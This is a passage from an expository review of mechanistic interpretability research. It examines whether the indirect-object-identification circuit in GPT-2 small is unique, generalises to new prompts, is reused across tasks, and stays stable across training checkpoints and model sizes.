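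They found 85 circuits in this network that performed the task perfectly on their own. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, which made more than 45,000 explanations in total. The median number of explanations they found rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

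These counts probably overstate the problem for circuits like IOI. The test just checked whether each circuit gave the right answers, and XOR has only four possible inputs. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with unnecessary parts added. They also did not have to pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which can expose a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, and a language model has to compute far more than that with its components.

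Still, the problem can persist in larger networks. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues also argue that choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Any of several circuits may do if researchers only want to predict or control a model's behaviour, but to claim that the model works in one particular way, they also have to rule out the alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures the kind of instability in language models that we would expect if several circuits were equally good, but it notes that a small sample or a noisy search could also produce it.

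## Whether a circuit holds when the prompt changes

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using sentences from 15 templates that each repeat exactly one name. GPT-2 small also correctly completes many sentences outside those templates. It could do this with the same heads in the same roles, the same heads in new roles, or different heads.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on two kinds of sentence much like the adversarial ones that Wang and colleagues had tried on the full model:

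- **DoubleIO** inserts "Mary was happy" between the opening clause, "When John and Mary went to the store", and the part where John gives a drink, so both names repeat.
- **TripleIO** also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

The right answer is still "Mary", but the three-step algorithm again leaves no name to output. Removing only the most frequent name would also fail, because in the TripleIO sentence that name is "Mary".

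The researchers ran the published circuit and the full model on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Sentences | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit divided by model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model does worse on the new sentences, though a logit difference of 2.118 still makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". The circuit's score hardly changes, and it picks the right name almost every time. The circuit is therefore a poor description of the model, since a faithful circuit would get worse where the model does.

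### How the ablation gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues call the cause *S2 hacking*, after their label for the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John". It comes from the way the test runs the circuit:

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition work at every position, so they respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Duplicate token head 3.0 responds about equally to both.
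2. The published circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in ordinary IOI sentences. The test therefore replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average.
3. The only repetition signal left is about "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the circuit, it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary".
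4. The name movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

The subject is the wrong answer in all of these sentences, so a circuit that can detect only the subject's repetition will nearly always be right. Choosing which positions to leave running determines in advance which name the circuit avoids. Ordinary IOI sentences do not reveal this, because the subject is the only name that repeats in them.

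Some heads, including induction head 6.9 and S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, favour the second "John" even in the full model. This helps explain how the model handles DoubleIO at all, but the study does not establish why these heads favour that name. In both example sentences the second "John" is the more recent repeat, so a preference for recent repeats might explain it.

A similar problem affects ordinary IOI sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared which of the two names the circuit and GPT-2 small chose on each prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. With only two names to choose from, this means the circuit was right on about 85% of the sentences the model got wrong.

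The researchers then searched for heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse. Some of the restored heads change where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attend, and others change the keys at the names. The model gets only 225 of the 26,000 test sentences wrong, so the original circuit's failure to reproduce most of those errors barely affects the average logit difference.

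Small changes in wording can also affect parts of the behaviour that the circuit was not meant to cover. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used eight objects across 300 IOI prompts. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. They counted any next word except the correct name as a failure, so the object may mostly affect whether the model predicts a name at all.

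### Circuits for the new sentences

To find out how the full model handles DoubleIO, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the paths that the test had cut. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads brought the circuit closest to the full model. This added 10 edges to the published circuit's 110. TripleIO needed 20 additional edges because "Mary" repeats twice.

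They also repeated the original path patching on the new sentences. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to add to the circuit. The same heads also detected repetition, but they now sent signals about both names.

| Sentences | Heads shared with the published circuit | Edges shared | New circuit's distance from the model, in logits | Published circuit's distance |
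|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 100% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| TripleIO | 100% | 85% | 0.25 | 1.95 |

The evidence that the model reuses the heads is good, because the patching could have identified different ones. The edge percentages are less informative. The researchers started from the published circuit and added edges to it, so the percentages mainly reflect how many they added.

The new circuits are also only moderately faithful, at 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO. On DoubleIO, the new circuit is hardly closer to the model than the published one, since it scores too low where the published circuit scores too high.

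The new circuits also don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues traced this to previous token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appears first. But on the published account, a stronger signal that "Mary" repeats should make the name movers attend less to that name, which would hurt performance. They left the details to later work.

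### Seven versions of one task

Nainani and colleagues changed one feature of the prompts and tested one model. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested 32 versions of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were IOI, addition, finishing a repeated list of names, and *entity binding*, in which a model has to track which object is in which box.

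The seven versions of IOI included each name order alone, both orders together, sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. Another version, almost the same as DoubleIO, inserted a filler clause, such as "Mary was talking on the phone", before the part where John gives a drink.

For each version, the researchers used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method, to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then tested that circuit on a second version that differed in one respect, and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on the second version. The first circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower by more than scores would typically vary between samples of test prompts. The median allowance for this variation was 5.6 percentage points.

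| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven IOI pairs and in neither direction for the other. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first of eight objects scored only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth, while the circuit for recalling the eighth scored 0.93.

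Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way failure could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. A third possibility, based on the scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, is that the search sometimes found a poor circuit.

| Circuit found on | Tested on Mary first (ABBA) | John first (BABA) | Both orders | Filler | Letters | Three people |
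|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first (ABBA) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| John first (BABA) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Filler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The BABA circuit scored 0.89 on the filler sentences, compared with 0.56 for the circuit found on those sentences. It also beat the three-person circuit on three-person sentences. The allowance for chance does not account for these results because it includes only variation in the test prompts, not variation in the search for circuits.

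Rai and colleagues repeated many of the IOI tests in GPT-2 small by patching each edge directly, which avoids the errors of a gradient estimate such as EAP-IG. With EAP-IG, the filler circuit had failed on ordinary sentences, scoring 0.55 against 0.73. With direct patching, it matched the ordinary circuit at 0.94, so the earlier failure was probably an error in the gradient estimate.

Two other failures persisted. The ABBA circuit still did badly on BABA sentences, at 0.54 against 0.94, whereas the BABA circuit worked on both orders. The name and letter circuits each still failed on the other's prompts, at 0.62 against 0.90 on letters and 0.65 against 0.94 on names. But the letter prompts change more than the vocabulary. They end in "Person", which has already appeared before each letter, so the heads process a different kind of repetition.

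### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit study averages over its prompts, so it could merge several mechanisms without anyone noticing. To see whether this happens, Rai and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for one circuit using 600 prompts from two tasks, half IOI sentences and half repeated lists. All the circuits in the next table have the same number of edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on repeated lists |
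|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit does badly on the other task, so the tasks seem to need different edges. But the circuit from the mixture does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. About 39% of the mixture circuit's edges are also in the IOI circuit but not the list circuit, 32% are in the list circuit but not the IOI circuit, and 27% are in both.

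This can happen because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts, so an edge that matters a lot to half of them still scores high enough to be included. The mixed circuit is no larger than the other two, so the single-task circuits must also contain many edges that could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

The two mechanisms do not always merge. When the researchers used plain EAP to search Llama for a single circuit for addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Still, most of the mixtures they tried gave a circuit that worked reasonably well on both tasks, and a reader could not tell from its faithfulness score that it combined two mechanisms.

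Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching for a circuit, a method they call *data-driven circuit discovery*. They score every edge on each prompt separately, group prompts with similar scores, and then find a circuit for each group. On a mixture of IOI sentences and repeated lists in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Most of the IOI groups also matched a version of the task, such as sentences with three people.

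The method was less successful within a single task. It put the two versions in different groups for all seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. But the groups' circuits clearly specialized in different versions in only four of those pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores did not consistently beat random grouping. The method is useful for finding possible differences in mechanism, which researchers then have to test.

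### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one pass through the model and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the heads that contribute directly to the answer and works backwards:

1. It splits a head's QK matrix into separate directions, and measures what each earlier component wrote along each of them.
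2. It removes the most influential of these contributions, one at a time, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" that the attention depended on.
3. It repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals.

The researchers wrote 3,000 IOI sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders. They traced a circuit for each sentence the model completed correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order, and the template made little difference. Circuits in Pythia-160M mostly grouped by template instead. Those in Gemma-2 2B did not divide cleanly by name order or template.

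The two groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads. Name mover 9.9 is in both, but the signals that shape its query in one group are nearly unrelated or opposed to those in the other, with a negative cosine similarity. In a BABA sentence about Jack and Kelly, several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence, the correct name comes first, so it cannot be marked as second, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

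This detailed comparison uses one representative sentence for each name order, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to send a signal. But two other findings support the result. Kissane and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on, and Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's faithfulness depends on name order.

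Franco and colleagues also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits again grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals.

### Same heads, different circuits

Nainani and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit generalizes surprisingly well, while Rai and colleagues found that no pair of IOI versions in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the teams measured different things. Their results are compatible on the sentences that both teams studied. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on ordinary sentences scored 0.61 on the filler sentences, slightly better than the filler sentences' own circuit.

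Nainani and colleagues' strongest result is that the same 26 heads matter when both names repeat, which is good evidence that the heads are not specific to the original templates. But the model does not necessarily use a head in the same way on both kinds of prompt, as name mover 9.9 shows.

Finer units can also give the opposite impression. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in six tasks and five models. Typically, 88.6% of the heads and MLPs in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task, compared with 3.9% for individual neurons. Some of the overlap in heads and MLPs is unavoidable. In Gemma-2 2B, each circuit had about 23 components, and the shared ones were nearly all among the model's 26 MLPs, so any two circuits had to overlap heavily.

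Shared *edges* are harder to interpret. The 92% overlap for DoubleIO comes from extending a short list of edges by hand. Rai and colleagues searched from scratch for each version and kept about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small. Their circuits for ordinary, filler and three-person sentences overlapped by 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.58 overlap between circuits from two halves of the same version. Random circuits overlapped by 0.026. Changing the prompt therefore made little difference beyond the usual instability of the search. The overlap of 0.30 between names and letters is low enough to suggest a real change.

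Even if the circuits for two kinds of prompt share very few edges, that doesn't prove the prompts use different mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name every time.

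But the two circuits may not both describe what the intact model does. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained over 90% of the second circuit's edges. The second circuit must therefore either depend on the few edges it shares with the first or work only when the rest of the network is switched off. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three edges, which is fewer than in the shortest chain from a repeated name to the answer in the published account.

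*Transferred faithfulness* most directly measures whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt accounts for behaviour on another, but it can mislead. A poor search can make one shared mechanism look like two separate ones, as happened with the filler sentences, and S2 hacking can let a circuit succeed on prompts where its explanation fails. The failures to transfer between names and letters are more convincing because they occurred in both directions and in all three models, and persisted in GPT-2 small under direct patching. For name order, the transfer results and the circuits traced prompt by prompt both indicate that GPT-2 small treats the two orders differently, although Wang and colleagues described one circuit for both.

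## Whether different tasks share a circuit

A circuit that held for every wording of an IOI sentence would still explain only how the model picks between two names. Language models can do a vast number of such narrow tasks. If each task used its own components, researchers would need a separate circuit for every task, and the whole collection would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examined whether tasks share components by comparing the IOI circuit with the circuit for a task that looks quite different.

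### From names to colours

In the Colored Objects task, the model reads one solved example and then a question such as "On the table, there is a green mug, a black pen, and a yellow bowl. What color is the mug?" The right answer is "Green". The model again has to copy one of several candidates from earlier in the text, although the task involves no names or gifts.

GPT-2 small does poorly on these questions, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the path patching for IOI in the larger model and found the same kinds of head, except for the negative name movers. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right name. The equivalent head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. This head mattered more to the logit difference than any other.

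The researchers then traced the Colored Objects circuit in the same way.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | Duplicate token and induction heads respond to the repeated name | Mostly the same heads respond to the repeated object |
| Direct the mover heads | S-inhibition heads turn them away from the repeated name | "Content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about |
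| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the other name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | Head 19.1 lowers the repeated name | Head 19.1 has little effect |

Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherers by blocking those heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers made no difference.

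When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the patching, the two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them, or 78%. The three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The count covers only attention heads because the MLPs ran normally throughout. The researchers chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so 78% is not an estimate of the overlap between two arbitrary tasks.

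### Making the idle heads work

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one less than half the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they did not help the mover heads select the right colour. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, a common sign that a head is inactive.

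Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, as their roles in IOI would suggest.

| Heads with altered attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| The three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which colours were wrong, so the intervention can't be used to improve the model in practice. The gain from head 19.1 is also unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

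More informatively, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled on average. The S-inhibition heads therefore steered the mover heads on coloured-object questions just as they do on IOI sentences. This is good evidence that the two types of head work as a unit that is not specific to IOI, even though GPT-2 medium doesn't use it well here.

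The researchers suggested, but did not test, that timing could explain the failure. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object to look for may arrive too late.

### Tasks with less in common

Merullo and colleagues also traced two other tasks in GPT-2 medium and found that the model does not simply use the same heads for everything. Only three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit were also in the IOI circuit, and all three were induction heads. The circuit for prompts such as "The capital of France is" shared four of its 16 components with the IOI circuit, all of them mover heads.

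But these fractions probably understate the overlap. Nine components in each of these circuits are MLPs, which the IOI circuit leaves out by design, so they can't count as shared. Among attention heads alone, the overlap is three of nine for greater-than and four of seven for capitals. The published circuits in GPT-2 small also share induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, though in different roles.

In larger models, two tasks may use similar mechanisms in different heads. The researchers listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits for each of two tasks, IOI and Colored Objects. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover. This preliminary check covered only the last step, but it shows that a low count of shared heads does not rule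 out a shared method.

### Counting connections instead of heads

Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for any two of their tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, though the edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

Larger models gave a similar result. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks, including IOI, Colored Objects and greater-than, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median edge overlap between tasks was 0.11, whereas Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between versions of a single task. Differences in circuit size partly explain the low figure. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the one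 for Colored Objects had 3.00%, so the overlap between circuits of those sizes could not exceed about 0.24.

The 2025 study tested whether models separate grammar from abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. Edge overlap gave little evidence of this, since circuits for two grammatical tasks overlapped only slightly more than other pairs. But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits did better on tasks of their own type, whether grammatical or not.

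The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether one can do the other's task, especially when the overlap is moderate. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming the country of a capital city. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on the other task.

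The same problem arises when researchers compare two models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two transformers trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, one with ordinary weights and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Their circuits appeared to share most of their attention heads but few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. However, many heads had tied scores, and the overlap in heads fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

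### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks could also share components just because every task needs them. Merullo and colleagues did not report whether removing their 25 shared heads would also damage unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani ran this kind of test on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions and hard science questions.

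A prompt's circuit is the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. *Consistency* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

*Specificity* means that removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. If $\Delta_A(S_B)$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zero ablation of task $B$'s circuit, $S_B$, then

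$$\text{specificity gap}(A) = \Delta_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(S_B)$$

If removing addition's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

The researchers found the circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods use gradients, but RelP treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants and needs only one backward pass. The researchers repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the units.

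| Units | Search method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy far more than removing random components of the same types, but removing the IOI circuit hurt addition about as much as removing the addition circuit did. Neuron circuits are specific to a task, but few of the neurons that matter for one prompt matter for most of the others.

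The results for RelP circuits of heads and MLPs are harder to interpret. Removing these circuits did only slightly more damage than removing random components, so there was little damage that could be specific to a task. The average gap of 5.4 points also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, while it was close to zero in the other three models. Mean ablation gave the same overall pattern for both methods.

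Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit but not in the circuit for another task, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. So even a set of whole heads and MLPs can sometimes matter mainly for one task.

### When the method matters more than the task

The choice of search method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

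MLPs account for much of the overlap between circuits. EAP-IG selects mostly MLPs, which made up 93.5% of the components in its circuits for one Gemma model and 98.5% for the other. The Gemma circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, although the two tasks have no obvious connection. RelP's circuits included more attention heads, mostly in later layers.

The two methods agreed that heads and MLPs are consistent across tasks and that neurons are specific to particular tasks. But they disagreed about which components belong in a circuit, so a list of components from one automated method is weak evidence by itself of how a model does a task.

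### Reusable parts or coarse units

The overlap may mean that models learn general-purpose parts and use them for many tasks. Li and Subramani consider this possibility and note that reuse might help a model generalize. If so, researchers could explain a part once and recognize it elsewhere, which would address the worry that every task needs a new circuit.

Alternatively, a whole head or MLP may be too coarse a unit. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use entirely different neurons. Both circuits would then include the MLP even though the tasks shared no computation.

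All six tasks share 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B, and these give some support to each reading. Fourteen are MLPs, which probably do at least partly different work for different tasks, since neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, but head 15.18 attends to the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. Head 15.18 looks like a reusable part, though an attention pattern alone does not show what a head contributes.

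Counting shared components can't settle whether two tasks share a computation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that circuits for any two of its judging tasks in Gemma-3-12B share about half or more of their components, and treats this as a sign of shared computation. That may be correct for such similar tasks, but Li and Subramani found comparable overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions.

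Checking what a shared component does in each task is more useful. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head used in two tasks can produce different outputs for each. Its stronger evidence of reuse within a task is that certain heads produced the same outputs when the researchers asked for the task in different ways. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is convincing for a similar reason, since their prediction about how the S-inhibition heads affect the mover heads held on a new task. No comparable test exists for the shared MLPs.

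### Smaller units

Circuits become more specific when they are built from units smaller than whole components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Measuring each neuron's activation inside the MLP, instead of the MLP's output, made the circuits much smaller. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had often assumed they needed.

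Li and Subramani's results show that such a small circuit may leave out differences between individual prompts. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their average effect over prompts built from a few templates. A neuron can have a high average effect without mattering on most individual prompts, so a task can have a small circuit even if the neurons that matter vary from prompt to prompt.

Autoencoder features did not solve this problem either. In Gemma-2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size. But their average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits and over 90% for circuits of heads and MLPs.

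On IOI, removing the 256 features that most prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features which select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is consistent with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, because the features for "Mary" and "Anna" should differ even if the same heads move both names. A list of features shared across prompts can therefore miss a mechanism that a list of heads would capture.

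Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained on Python code. In the sparsest of these, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

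Even in that circuit, the components are not exclusive to the task. The four main ones have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. A person could feasibly examine the other 32, but could not do the same for an attention head in GPT-2 small. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable function, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

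These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so researchers have built only small ones. On more complex tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other work.

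## Whether other models, seeds and sizes have the same circuit

GPT-2 small is one model from one training run. If another model has "the same circuit" for a task, that could mean any of three things:

- **Same heads:** the heads with the same layer and number do the work.
- **Same roles:** the model has the same types of head, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads, wherever they are.
- **Same algorithm:** those types of head pass information to one another in the same order and reach the answer by the same steps.

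The first claim only makes sense for models with a shared history, such as two checkpoints from one training run. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 along with all their weights would leave GPT-2 small's output unchanged. If two models started from different random weights, there is no reason to expect head 9.6 in one to correspond to head 9.6 in the other.

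### Conflicting accuracy figures for GPT-2 small

Before comparing circuits, we need to know which models can do the task. Published accuracy figures for GPT-2 small on IOI range from 13% to over 99%, partly because researchers count different things as correct. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports the lowest figure and concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture, and reports a much higher figure for GPT-2 small.

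| Study | Prompts | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | Right name scores above the wrong one | 99.3% |
| He and colleagues | Pairs from 12 templates | Right name scores above the wrong one | 98.9% to 99.8% across six models |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, from 4 templates | First word generated is the right name | 79.7% |
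| Xu | 500, from one template | Right name scores above the wrong one | 57% |
| Xu | The same 500 | Right name is the top prediction | 13% |

The 79.7% is compatible with the 99.3% because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted every word other than the right name as a mistake. Most of the mistakes came from their prompts about "the keys". Five random sets of prompts gave scores between 79.7% and 85.7%.

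The most likely explanation for the 57% is that it comes from a different model, since it uses the same measure as the 99.3% and ordinary IOI sentences. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), describes its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with the nanoGPT code on FineWeb, a web corpus. That model has GPT-2 small's architecture but not OpenAI's weights. The paper that reports the 57% doesn't specify which weights it used, so this is an inference. The architecture doesn't prevent a high score, since all six of He and colleagues' models do the task almost perfectly.

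### Circuits over 300 billion tokens of training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints for each size. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

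Each type of head appeared after a similar amount of training, regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterward. Successor heads emerged at about the same time as induction heads. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned IOI. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period, but their strength and how quickly they developed varied more.

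Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time the necessary heads take to form may limit how fast a model learns.

The heads responsible for a task kept changing during training even after the model had learned it, though performance stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it.

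Heads don't always change when training continues. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the FineWeb model for another 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, and the same five heads passed the test for induction before and after. But the extra training covered only about half a billion tokens of similar English text, far less than the span over which Pythia's heads changed.

Circuits in larger Pythia models were generally more stable and had more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Larger models have more heads and MLPs in total, so the correlation does not show that they use a more complicated method. Circuit size fluctuated considerably during training, with no clear pattern.

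### How they judged that the algorithm was the same

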